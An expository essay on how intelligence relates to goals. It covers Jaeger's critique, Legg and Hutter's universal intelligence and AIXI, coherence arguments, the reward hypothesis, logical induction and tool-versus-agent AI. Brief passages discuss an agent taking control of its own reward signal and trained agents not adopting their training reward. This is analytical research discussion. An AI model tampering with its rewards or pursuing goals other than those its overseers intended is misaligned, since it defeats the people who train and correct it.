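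The experiment is some evidence against the claim that algorithms have only the purposes people give them. Nobody gave these programs a purpose, yet the ones that copied themselves persisted and the others disappeared, much as in natural selection. But people designed a language with copying commands and kept the computer running whatever the programs did. The programs copy patterns of bytes and don't build the machine that runs them, so they are not self-producing in Rosen and Jaeger's sense. The experiment shows that something like evolution can begin in a computer without a target, but it doesn't show that a cell is a computer.

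### Relevance that nobody listed

Machine learning offers a more direct reply to the argument from relevance. The frame problem arose for systems whose programmers wrote down facts and rules. A language model instead learns from examples which parts of a text matter for predicting the next word. Consider the sentence "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big." The word "it" refers to the trophy, but if we change "big" to "small", it refers to the suitcase. A modern language model interprets both sentences correctly, although nobody gave it a rule about trophies or a list of relevant features. It gives the earlier words different weights, which it calculates afresh for each text.

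Jaeger (2023) replies in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that such patterns are "fully precoded in the data" and that people choose the data and the training objective. People do choose both, but the objective of predicting the next word contains no information about whether size matters when someone packs a trophy. And if a pattern is precoded just because a learner could find it in the data, then everything a child learns from the world is precoded too.

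Jaeger is more convincing when he says that nothing is good or bad for the model itself. The size of the trophy is relevant to the sentence, and perhaps to someone who is packing, but it doesn't matter to the model. Identifying what is relevant to a task is therefore different from having things matter to oneself. Learned systems clearly do the first, so the third premise fails to rule that out.

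### Two claims about organisms and machines

Jaeger argues that organisms realize relevance because they make and maintain themselves, and that no algorithm fully captures how they do it. In his 2023 paper, he also predicts that true artificial general intelligence is "extremely unlikely" within the current algorithmic framework.

The 2023 paper lists seven characteristics of general intelligence: reasoning, problem solving, learning, common sense, setting one's own goals, dealing with ambiguity, and finding new ways to represent knowledge. Jaeger argued that only the first three can be properly formalised. He saw no realistic prospect of progress on the other four, though he allowed that algorithms might outdo people at specific tasks.

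By late 2026, AI systems often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Tasks like these are often ill-defined at the start. A system asked to find out why a large program is slow isn't told which of several thousand files matter, so it has to decide what to read, what to ignore and when to try something else. Solving an old mathematical problem may also require a new way of representing it. Jaeger's prediction has therefore fared badly on ambiguity, new representations and much of common sense, but better on goals, because people still choose what to train the systems for and usually what to use them for.

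He could defend the prediction by saying he meant general intelligence "beyond mere mimicry", but a system that proves something nobody had proved before has no earlier proof to mimic. If everything an algorithm achieves counts as mimicry, we can no longer learn anything from the prediction about what machines can achieve.

Jaeger restated his views in a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (July 2026). He said that organisms make up their rules as they go along, so any model of one will be incomplete. He now reads Rosen as making this more modest claim, and he thinks Rosen's diagram did not fit a real cell until Hofmeyr corrected it. He accepted that computational models are useful and that brains do some computing. He did not rule out a self-maintaining device with its own judgement, though he thinks it is a long way off. He said that if intelligence is only problem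 solving, "we see plenty of intelligent behavior in current AI".

Other parts of the interview are harder to defend. Jaeger said that AI models had been plateauing, but they improved rapidly over the following months. He also said there had been "absolutely zero progress" on the frame problem since the 1950s. Nobody has a general theory of relevance, but a system that can find the few files that matter among thousands is progress on the problem that Dennett's robots couldn't solve. Jaeger says his argument is about what the design of these machines allows and is not empirical. But if such an argument implies that a machine can't do something, and the machine then does it, the argument must contain a mistake.

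Jaeger had applied the point about incomplete models to the brain in a February talk, *The Cyborg Myth*. Hans Moravec and David Chalmers had imagined replacing a person's neurons one by one with artificial devices that do the same job, to argue that a mind doesn't depend on what it is made of. Jaeger objects that we can't list everything a neuron might do, because its behaviour depends on its history, its neighbours and the chemicals around it, so we could never be sure that a device was equivalent. This is a good reason to be cautious about replacing neurons. But it doesn't show that the activities missing from our list contribute to thinking, since some may only keep the neuron alive.

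Much of the prediction about machines has failed, but that doesn't refute the claim about organisms, because the two could do the same thing in different ways, as birds and aeroplanes do when they fly. The failure does remove an important support for the claim, since Jaeger and colleagues argued that organisms are not computational partly on the grounds that algorithms can't handle ill-defined problems. Their point about incomplete models is still plausible, but our models of storms and rivers are incomplete too, so this doesn't set living things apart. Organisms might differ in that things matter to them because they must keep themselves alive, but they could still pursue their goals by computing.

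## How do formal theories measure intelligence by goals?

Some computer scientists measure an agent's intelligence only by how well it achieves goals, regardless of what it is made of or whether anything matters to it. Legg and Hutter made the best-known attempt to express this as a number. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and looked for common features. They concluded that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...", and then defined each part of that phrase mathematically.

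### The agent and its environment

In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent sends back an action. The agent is a policy, and the environment is a similar rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history.

In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps both coins if she is right. With fair coins, she should always guess one, because one head comes up half the time, while no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time. If each coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, two heads come up 64 per cent of the time, and a good player who keeps count will switch to guessing two.

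The agent also has to find out what its goal is. Building in a goal would limit each agent to that goal, and explaining the goal would require the agent to understand language. Legg and Hutter therefore use reward to convey the goal, as a trainer uses treats to teach a dog a trick. In a narrow sense, every agent in the framework has the same goal, to collect as much reward as possible, but the environment determines what earns it, such as winning at chess or solving a puzzle. They allow that an agent might be intelligent in some abstract sense without any goal, but think its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence.

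How agents compare also depends on when their rewards arrive. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 a turn from the start, while another explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 a turn. After 100 turns the first leads 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the second leads 936 to 900. Researchers often discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but the result then depends on the rate. Legg and Hutter instead consider only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, which makes the timing of rewards part of each environment's definition.

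### A score across all environments

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, which is the only answer marked correct on intelligence tests. The more complicated formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5.

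Their measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A trillion zeros in a row have a low K, because a short loop prints them, while a long series of random coin tosses usually has no description much shorter than itself. The program must run on some universal Turing machine, one that can imitate any other Turing machine. Legg and Hutter call the chosen one the reference machine. The universal intelligence of a policy π is then

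Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every computable environment μ with a bounded total reward, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. Each extra bit in an environment's shortest program halves its weight.

Suppose there were only two environments, with K = 1 and K = 3:

| | Weight | Agent A's expected reward | Agent B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler environment (K = 1) | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
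| More complex environment (K = 3) | 1/8 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Weighted total | | 0.4625 | 0.325 |

Agent B earns more reward altogether, but A scores higher because it does well where the weight is.

For the same reason, the chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because it can only play chess, which has a small weight. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards would score higher. Planning also raises an agent's score. In an environment modelled on a playground slide, resting on the first two turns earns a total reward of about 0.047, while climbing on the first turn earns nothing but lets the agent slide down on the second for 0.25. An agent that considers only the next reward rests, so it has to look two turns ahead to choose climbing.

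Averaging over environments also keeps luck from counting as intelligence. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who offers someone twenty $10 notes, one at a time. Saying yes pays the first twelve times, but on the thirteenth offer he will shoot the person if they say yes. A dull person who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Saying yes was still the intelligent choice, because in most environments with that history it would have paid again.

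The formula has no term for how an agent chooses its actions. An enormous table of prepared responses would score as highly as a clever algorithm with the same behaviour. Legg and Hutter accept this because they care about how well a system works. Unlike McCarthy's definition, their formula measures the whole ability to achieve goals, not just its computational part, and uses computation only to describe the environments.

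### AIXI

AIXI, an agent Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, weighted by 2^(−K), and adjusts the weights as evidence arrives. It then takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

Suppose two hypotheses about the environment fit the evidence equally well, again with K = 1 and K = 3. Their weights of 1/2 and 1/8 give them probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent. One action would earn 0.5 in the simpler environment and nothing in the other, while a second would earn 0.3 in the simpler environment and 1 in the other. The expected rewards of the two actions are 0.40 and 0.44, so AIXI takes the second, even though the first is better in the more probable environment.

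No computer can run AIXI. To find the shortest program for an environment, a computer would have to rule out all the shorter ones, but some of those run forever, and no general method can identify which. Even if K were known, working through every possible future would take far too long. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the score as only "asymptotically computable", meaning that a computer can approach it but never finish calculating it. Turning the definition into a practical test is therefore not straightforward.

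Legg and Hutter replied to this sort of worry by pointing out that mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although nobody can check a sequence for every regularity. This is a good defence of a definition that we can't apply exactly, but it doesn't help if the definition's answers depend on an arbitrary choice.

### Changing the reference machine

K depends on the reference machine, because a task that needs a long program in one language may need only a short one in another. Switching machines changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them. Because the weights are powers of two, a difference of two bits multiplies or divides a weight by four, even when K is in the billions and two bits are negligible by comparison.

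In the example, suppose we choose a machine on which the two program lengths are swapped. Agent A now scores 0.9 × 1/8 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.1625 and agent B scores 0.4 × 1/8 + 1.0 × 1/2 = 0.55, so B now ranks above A although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large it can be. A prior is the set of weights an agent gives to possible worlds before it has any evidence. They constructed a "dogmatic" prior that favours an arbitrary computable policy, such as doing nothing. For that policy, the prior gives most of its weight to a world that behaves normally until the agent acts, and then never gives any reward again.

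With one choice of numbers, AIXI gives this hellish world a probability of about 91 per cent. Acting then has an expected reward of at most 0.09, so AIXI does nothing as long as the expected reward of doing nothing is above 0.1. It never gets the evidence that would correct its mistake, because the hellish world and the normal one look identical to an agent that does nothing.

An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score when measured with an ordinary reference machine. Any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the highest possible score if the reference machine is chosen to suit it, so even doing nothing can count as almost perfectly intelligent. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a prior that prevents AIXItl, a version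 of AIXI with limited computing resources, from taking any action.

Such machines look contrived, but they are hard to exclude in a principled way. We could require a short translation between the chosen machine and some standard one, but then we have to choose the standard. The translation for a dogmatic machine can also be short. In the example above, translating in one direction takes about four bits. The length in the other direction depends partly on how complex the favoured policy is, and a policy of doing nothing is very simple. Markus Müller tried to identify the most natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, but his method turned out to have no solution.

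Another remedy is to make the agent explore more, so that it can overcome a bad prior. Researchers have defined an exploring agent whose average performance approaches the best possible, whatever the reference machine. But it has to try actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

Others reject the weighting itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes Legg and Hutter's attempt to relate intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but not their appeal to Occam's razor. Oldenburg and colleagues point out that any such weighted sum assumes we can compare success in different environments, which pluralists about intelligence deny. The swapped example partly supports the pluralists. If one agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one, it ranks higher whatever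 the weights. But if each agent does better in some environments, the ranking depends on the weights.

### From preferences to utility

Legg and Hutter's agents receive their goals from outside as reward. Economists usually start from an agent's own preferences. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern identified conditions under which we can represent preferences by a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Their theorem is about lotteries, which give each outcome some probability, and it has four conditions:

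- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's preferences, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

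An agent meets all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function under which it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Suppose a woman who meets the conditions likes tea best, then coffee, then water, and finds coffee exactly as good as a 70 per cent chance of tea and a 30 per cent chance of water. We can set the utility of tea at 1 and of water at 0, which puts coffee at 0.7. The theorem then implies that she will prefer a 40 per cent chance of tea to a 50 per cent chance of coffee, with water otherwise in both cases, because the expected utilities are 0.4 and 0.35. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the choice of zero point and unit on a temperature scale.

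Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the usual reason an agent should meet these conditions, which is that others can exploit one that doesn't. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea, and will pay a penny for each improvement. Starting with tea, he pays for water, then coffee, then tea, so he ends up with the same drink and three pence less. Levine suggests that competition may weed out such agents, leaving those that we can model well as maximising something. Researchers call these coherence arguments, and some have used them to predict that advanced AI will pursue goals.

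### What coherence leaves open

Rohin Shah rejected that prediction in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. If outcomes are whole histories of the world, any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to the history in which it makes exactly those twitches and 0 to every other history. Similarly, the man who paid three pence was not exploited if he enjoys swapping drinks. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that coherence therefore doesn't rule out any behaviour, including behaviour without a goal.

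Shah's logic is sound, and it shows that a prediction about goals needs a further assumption about what the agent cares about. If we assume that the man cares only about his final drink and his money, then paying to go in a circle is a mistake. Ronny Fernandez accepted the argument as technically sound in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) also argued against Shah's conclusion in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. The claim that coherence arguments imply a force towards goals is weaker than the claim that they logically imply goals, and it is compatible with Shah's point. An agent that already wants certain outcomes has a reason to remove inconsistencies that prevent it from getting them, but a robot that only twitches has no such reason.

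The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed an earlier step. In *There are no coherence theorems*, an AI Alignment Forum post written with Dan H, he argues that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes the four conditions and does not prove that agents who violate them are exploitable. He mainly disputes completeness. A person may have no preference between a career in law and one in music, and still have none when the law job pays slightly more. This person isn't indifferent between the two, because an indifferent person would choose law for the extra money.

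Someone with such incomplete preferences can avoid being exploited by never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Without this rule, she might swap the better-paid law job for the music job and then the music job for the worse-paid law job, and end up with less than she started with. The rule prevents such losses, so the threat of exploitation gives her no reason to complete her preferences. Once she has turned down the better-paid law job, the rule does make her act as if she preferred the music job to the worse-paid law job. But this depends on the order of the offers, and it doesn't show that she had a single utility function all along.

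Even an agent with a utility function may be unable to compute the best action. Levine calls the assumption of unlimited computation a serious drawback of the classical picture, and describes an alternative from neuroscience called active inference. In this theory, a goal is a probability distribution over observations, and the agent acts to make its observations unsurprising under that distribution. If the distribution strongly favours a body temperature of 37 degrees, feeling cold is surprising, and the agent puts on a coat. Part of this is equivalent to utility maximisation, with the logarithm of each observation's probability as its utility. The agent also values gaining information directly, which requires less computation than planning far ahead and can substitute for it, and it can use approximate beliefs.

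### Can reward express every goal?

Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising expected total reward. The hypothesis and McCarthy's definition of intelligence together imply that solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly which goals the hypothesis covers, treating a goal as a set of preferences over histories, or over lotteries between histories.

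If those preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, a reward can always express them, because we can define each step's reward as the change that step makes to the utility of the history so far. But calculating that reward may require remembering the whole history. Reinforcement learning usually relies on a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward can express the preferences if and only if they also meet a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference.

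The fifth condition is about putting the same first step, t, in front of two different histories. This must multiply the difference in their utilities by a factor, γ(t), between 0 and 1, which depends only on t. The utility of t followed by a history h is then

u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the first step. The factor γ(t) is a discount on what follows, and unlike an ordinary discount rate it may differ from step to step.

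A man who likes variety violates this condition. He prefers Italian food on Tuesday if he ate Chinese on Monday, and Chinese if he ate Italian. Multiplying a difference by a number between 0 and 1 can shrink or remove it but can't reverse it, so no Markov reward produces both preferences. David Abel and colleagues had already shown in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that Markov rewards can't express some tasks. In this case, the problem is easily fixed by including Monday's dinner in what the man observes on Tuesday.

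Risk aversion can cause the same problem. Suppose an agent receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If it cares enough about a predictable total, it always picks the opposite of the first reward. The total is then always 1, but the agent's choice depends on the first reward. Again, adding that reward to its observations solves the problem.

Goals with limits are harder to express. Suppose a factory's owners want the highest expected income for which expected pollution is at most 10 tonnes. Plan A earns 2 million and emits 10 tonnes, plan B earns 3 million and emits 16 tonnes, and plan C, closing down, earns and emits nothing. The owners prefer A to B because B breaks the limit. But suppose they will toss a coin, close down if it lands heads, and otherwise follow their chosen plan. B now has expected emissions of 8 tonnes and an expected income of 1.5 million,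 compared with 1 million for A, so they prefer B. This violates independence, and adding to what the owners observe won't remove the violation.

Bowling and colleagues conclude that such a goal doesn't meet their conditions. A defender of the reward hypothesis could say that the owners should put a price on pollution instead, which would give them an ordinary utility function. That may be good advice, but following it would change their goal. The result therefore supports the hypothesis for a large and precisely defined class of goals, but not for everything people call a goal. Bowling and colleagues also point out that people's irrational choices don't refute the hypothesis, because people can have a goal and pursue it badly.

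Legg and Hutter's environments can base rewards on the whole history, so the fifth condition matters less for their measure than the first four. It is also unclear whose goal the reward in their measure expresses. Bowling and colleagues separately treat the case where a designer has the preferences and an agent only receives the reward. Levine warns that an agent trained on a reward often does not adopt that reward as its own goal, especially when it later works in different surroundings.

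### Measures that fix no goal in advance

An agent that is very good at something other than collecting reward gets a low universal intelligence score. Jessica Taylor, who has worked on the theory of agents, thinks this is a mistake, because it would be silly to call a machine that makes vast numbers of paperclips unintelligent for making no staples. She proposes that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals, such as obtaining energy, which help with almost any final goal. A paperclip maker and a staple maker would both achieve such goals, so both could score highly.

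Taylor offers this as a rough definition and accepts that it may have conceptual problems. The definition gives a low score to an agent that wants to die as soon as possible, however cleverly it pursues that goal, and to a very impatient agent that won't invest in the future. On this measure, some goals lower an agent's intelligence, which matters for the orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. The definition also fits long projects better than single tasks. Someone who answers one hard mathematical question may show great intelligence without needing to gather energy or any other resource. Gathering resources may therefore be good evidence of intelligence in some agents, even if it isn't what intelligence is.

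Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, lets the goal be anything but charges for complicated ones. This addresses the problem in Shah's example, where the utility function simply listed the robot's twitches. On her definition, a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are some beliefs about the environment, ζ, and some utility function, U, such that every policy π′ with at least as much expected utility as π satisfies

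C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + g

C measures complexity by combining a program's length with the time and memory it needs. ζ₀ is a standard prior that favours simple environments, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far ζ departs from ζ₀. In words, π is intelligent if any policy that matches its success must be much more complex than a description of π's goals and beliefs.

Suppose the simplest policy that plays chess as well as a certain program has a complexity of 1,000 bits. If describing the goal of winning takes 150 bits and describing the beliefs takes 1, the program has goal-directed intelligence of at least 849 bits. A goal of making exactly the moves it makes would give a score of about zero, because describing that goal would take about 1,000 bits. The twitching robot also scores about zero if every utility function that explains its twitches is about as complex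 as the twitches.

Kosoy later found that the definition also works if C is replaced with Kolmogorov complexity, which ignores computing time. A chess program would then score low, since a short program could in principle search every possible game. In that version, changing the reference machine shifts every policy's score by at most a constant. This could reverse the ranking of two policies with close scores, but not of two whose scores are enormously far apart. With universal intelligence, changing the machine can reverse even an enormous gap.

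However, the penalty for beliefs looks too small. A prior that gives half its weight to ζ₀ and half to any one environment has a divergence of at most 1 bit, however contrived that environment is. For example, the environment could reward the agent for following a long list of random actions and punish every departure from it. Because the list is complex and the goal of collecting reward is simple, the pointless policy of following the list could get a high score. This is Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior again. Basing the penalty on the full description of the beliefs, as Kosoy does for the utility function, would seem to fix this.

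### Agents inside their worlds

All the measures so far separate the agent from its environment, with only actions and observations passing between them. Barandiaran and colleagues required an agent to distinguish itself from its surroundings, but in these theories the theorist draws the boundary. *Embedded Agency* (2018), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, examines the problems with this separation by contrasting Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who acts in the world that contains her. Alexei sees the screen and presses buttons, and nothing in the game can hurt him. Emmy has no such clearly defined input and output channels. She is made of the same material as her surroundings, and they can change how she thinks.

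AIXI is in Alexei's position. Its hypotheses are all computable environments, and AIXI itself is not computable, so none of them can contain it. It might learn to expect no more reward after dropping an anvil on a certain box, but it couldn't represent the fact that the box contains the machine that chooses its actions.

Reward causes a similar problem. Legg and Hutter wrote that their framework would become meaningless if an agent had complete control over its rewards, since the perfect agent would give itself the maximum, and they compared this to taking drugs. They thought a more accurate framework would include a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and issues rewards, but for simplicity they made it part of the environment. A real robot may be able to reach the device that issues its rewards, because the device is part of its physical surroundings.

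Demski and Garrabrant grouped the difficulties of an embedded agent under four headings. First, it has to work out what would follow from actions it won't take, even though it may be able to predict its choice from its own program. Second, it has to model a world larger than itself and reason without having worked out everything that follows from what it knows. Logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, partly addresses this problem of incomplete reasoning. Third, it has to ensure that its future self, or a more capable successor, will still pursue its goals. Fourth, it has to keep its parts from working towards goals that conflict with its own. AIXI avoids all four difficulties because its definition gives it unlimited computation, a program that never changes and no body.

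## Can a system be intelligent without having goals?

Legg and Hutter score an agent by the reward it earns. Removing the reward from AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, leaves a predictor that weighs every computable hypothesis against the evidence and never acts. Many people would call this predictor intelligent, although it has no obvious goal.

### Prediction and compression

Ray Solomonoff described such a predictor in 1964. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) notes that it does at least as well as any computable predictor, apart from a limited amount of error. Like AIXI, it cannot run on any computer, but many practical methods also combine predictors and give more weight to the accurate ones.

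Good prediction also allows data to be stored in less space. If a predictor gives an event probability p, a suitable code can record that event in about log₂(1/p) bits. If a town has 900 dry days and 100 wet ones, a plain list takes 1,000 bits, one for each day. A predictor that always gives dry weather a 90 per cent chance reduces this to about 469 bits. One that uses air pressure, and gives 99 per cent to the right answer every day, reduces it to about 15. Anyone with the same predictor and pressure readings could recover the full record from those bits.

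We could measure intelligence without mentioning reward by how far a system compresses data, but this measure counts every bit equally. In a film of a chess game played outdoors, the moving leaves account for far more bits than the chess moves, so a system that predicts leaves well could score higher than one that understands chess. To measure understanding of chess, someone has to decide that the moves matter more than the leaves.

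### Outputs per bit

Choi (2026) proposes another measure without rewards in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*. The intelligence density of a system S is

I(S) = log N(S) / C(S)

C is the length in bits of the system's full description, including its program and stored data. N is the number of independent outputs it can produce in response to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one does not help shorten the description of the other, so a rephrased answer doesn't count as a new one.

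Multiplication shows how the measure works. Choi estimates that a table of one-digit products takes 700 bits and that the written method taught in schools takes about 800 bits, including that table. The figures below count one output for each pair of numbers and allow 14 bits for each entry in the two-digit table.

| System | Size in bits | log₂ of outputs | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of one-digit products | 700 | 6.6 | 0.009 |
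| Table of two-digit products | 140,000 | 13.3 | 0.0001 |
| Written method, two-digit numbers | 800 | 13.3 | 0.017 |
| Written method, 100-digit numbers | 800 | 664 | 0.83 |

As the numbers get longer, the table's density falls, while the written method's density rises without limit. Choi says that a system "knows" a subject if its description stays the same size while its independent outputs increase without limit. A system that needs more storage for each new answer only memorises. An electronic circuit that adds numbers of a fixed length is in between. It needs about twice as many parts to handle numbers twice as long, so by Choi's definition it doesn't know addition, even though it computes sums.

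The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, later nicknamed Blockhead, that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to some length. It would talk like an intelligent person but only look up its answers. Choi calculates that a machine covering conversations of 100 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, needs 10^400 entries of about 1,300 bits each. Nobody could build it, because the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Block, however, was asking what we should think of such a machine if it existed. Choi's formula answers that question by giving the machine a density of about 10^−400, effectively zero, however well it talks, whereas Legg and Hutter's measure would give it full credit.

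But a system's density at a single task is a poor guide to its intelligence. If a brain holds 10^14 bits, as Choi estimates, a person multiplying 100-digit numbers has a density of about 7 × 10^−12, far below that of the one-digit multiplication table. Choi accepts that a system with many abilities will have a low density at each one, and relies instead on whether outputs can keep growing.

More seriously, the formula doesn't require the outputs to be correct. A program that repeats whatever someone types is only a few bits long, and its outputs are as independent as its inputs, so it "knows" its subject by the same test as the written method. A program that adds one to every product would also pass. Choi treats correctness separately, as relative to a subject, and says that a system with wrong outputs may still be a powerful generaliser. That is reasonable for a student who has learned the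 wrong rule, but not for the program that repeats its input. To exclude that program, we have to specify a task, such as multiplying, and count only the outputs that accomplish it.

Choi's one-sentence reply to the objection that intelligence requires goals is that the formula measures the computational capacity that makes it possible to achieve goals, and that nobody has to specify the goals. This is close to McCarthy's "computational part of the ability to achieve goals", except that the capacity counts even if nobody uses it. Choi also says that a knowing system must recognise when it has reached "the goal", but "the goal" here is only a condition for stopping. A man who multiplies 3 by 4 by repeated addition stops when his counter reads 4. A program can check a counter without caring about the answer, so Choi's reply is consistent. It shows that a system can have the capacity without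 goals of its own, although our choice of tasks still determines which capacities we count.

### A market in mathematical claims

Logical induction is a more detailed model of reasoning without goals. It deals with uncertainty about facts that follow from what we already know. Suppose a computer program prints the 87,653rd digit of π. We may know exactly how the program works and still not know what it will print, because we haven't done the calculation. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty, because it requires that if one claim implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. If the digit is 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is 7, so a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of the sum.

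Garrabrant and colleagues replace the perfect reasoner with a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The price is the market's probability that the statement is true, so 30 cents means 30 per cent. Every day, a separate process publishes newly proved theorems, and traders buy and sell shares. The traders are computer programs whose running time must not grow too fast as the days go by.

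A trader can be useful without understanding the statements it bets on. Suppose a share in some conjecture costs 30 cents and a share in its negation costs 50. A trader who buys both pays 80 cents and is certain to get a dollar, even if it has no information about the conjecture. Another trader might buy shares in "this digit of π is a 7" whenever they cost less than 9 cents. About one digit in ten is a 7, so it gains more than a cent a share on average. If prices left such opportunities open forever, these traders would make unlimited profits.

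The logical induction criterion rules this out by requiring that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The profits and losses include the value of the trader's shares in every situation that the published theorems do not yet exclude. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can meet the criterion. Their algorithm combines the orders of more and more traders each day and finds prices at which the combined trader can't gain.

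Finding such prices is hard because the orders depend on the prices. Consider the statement "the price of this statement is below 50 cents." At 40 cents the statement is true, so traders should buy it, and at 60 cents it is false, so they should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues require each trader's orders to change smoothly with the price. A trader that buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must then do neither at some price in between.

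Many other guarantees follow from this one criterion:

- Each statement's price settles down, and in the limit the prices obey the laws of probability.
- If a program can quickly list a series of theorems, the market learns to price them near a dollar, often long before anyone proves them individually.
- If the digits of π are hard to predict, the market learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10 per cent.
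- A statement's price never settles at zero or a dollar unless the axioms refute or prove it.

Logical induction doesn't require a preference about which statements are true. A market that prices a conjecture at 90 cents would do just as well if the conjecture turned out false, as long as it was right often enough about similar statements. The traders are programs that don't need to want money, and the algorithm eventually includes foolish ones as well as clever ones. Logical induction is therefore a precise model of good reasoning that has no utility function over the world. But the algorithm is extremely slow, and most of its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes.

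### A robot that follows a rule

Some systems that act on the world have no goals but appear to pursue them. In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Scott Alexander (2011) imagines a robot with a camera and a laser. It moves forward, scans its surroundings, and fires at anything whose image is blue enough. Someone watching would conclude that it wants to rid the world of blue objects.

Alexander describes a robot programmed to shoot at blue objects. When a grey projector produces a blue hologram, the robot keeps shooting at the hologram and never at the projector. If someone puts a colour-reversing lens over its camera, it doesn't resist, and afterwards it shoots yellow objects. Alexander concludes that it is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". Its makers may have wanted to destroy blue objects, but its program contains only a rule about when to fire.

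Alexander then adds a part with human-level intelligence, which can learn what a projector is but can't change the program. The robot now understands why its shots fail but keeps shooting, which suggests that a system could understand its situation without using that understanding to pursue anything. But Alexander describes the intelligent part as horrified to find itself shooting yellow things, so the robot isn't a clear case of an intelligent mind without goals.

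The robot lacks the flexibility of James's frog, which tries another way when the first one fails. In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai suggested a robot with the same behaviour but a different program. It represents the world as a grid of coloured cells, predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour, and prefers fewer blue cells. This robot chooses actions for their predicted results, although its picture of the world is too crude to represent the projector. The fact that a machine only follows a program therefore doesn't show that it has no goals, because a program can predict and compare outcomes.

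### Systems built to answer

Some researchers want to build very capable systems that don't pursue goals, mainly because they think such systems would be safer. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps as an example. It scores routes by distance and traffic, and displays the best one. A self-driving car might do the same calculation and then drive the route. Karnofsky called the first a tool and the second an agent. He thought nearly all existing software could work as a tool, because its designers could separate calculating the best action from carrying it out.

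In a 2019 report, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI could consist of many services. One might translate documents, another design computer chips, and others help to develop new services. Together they could do almost anything people wanted, although each would have a limited task and no long-term plans of its own. Drexler did not deny that people would also build agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* includes a passage in which he wrote that the importance of concerns about agents was "assumed, not debated".

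Whether a collection of services has a goal of its own depends largely on who assigns the tasks. If a person asks for a translation and then for a chip design, the goals are that person's. But if one service managed the others and kept assigning them tasks to increase a company's profit, the whole collection would pursue profit, even if none of the other services represented that goal.

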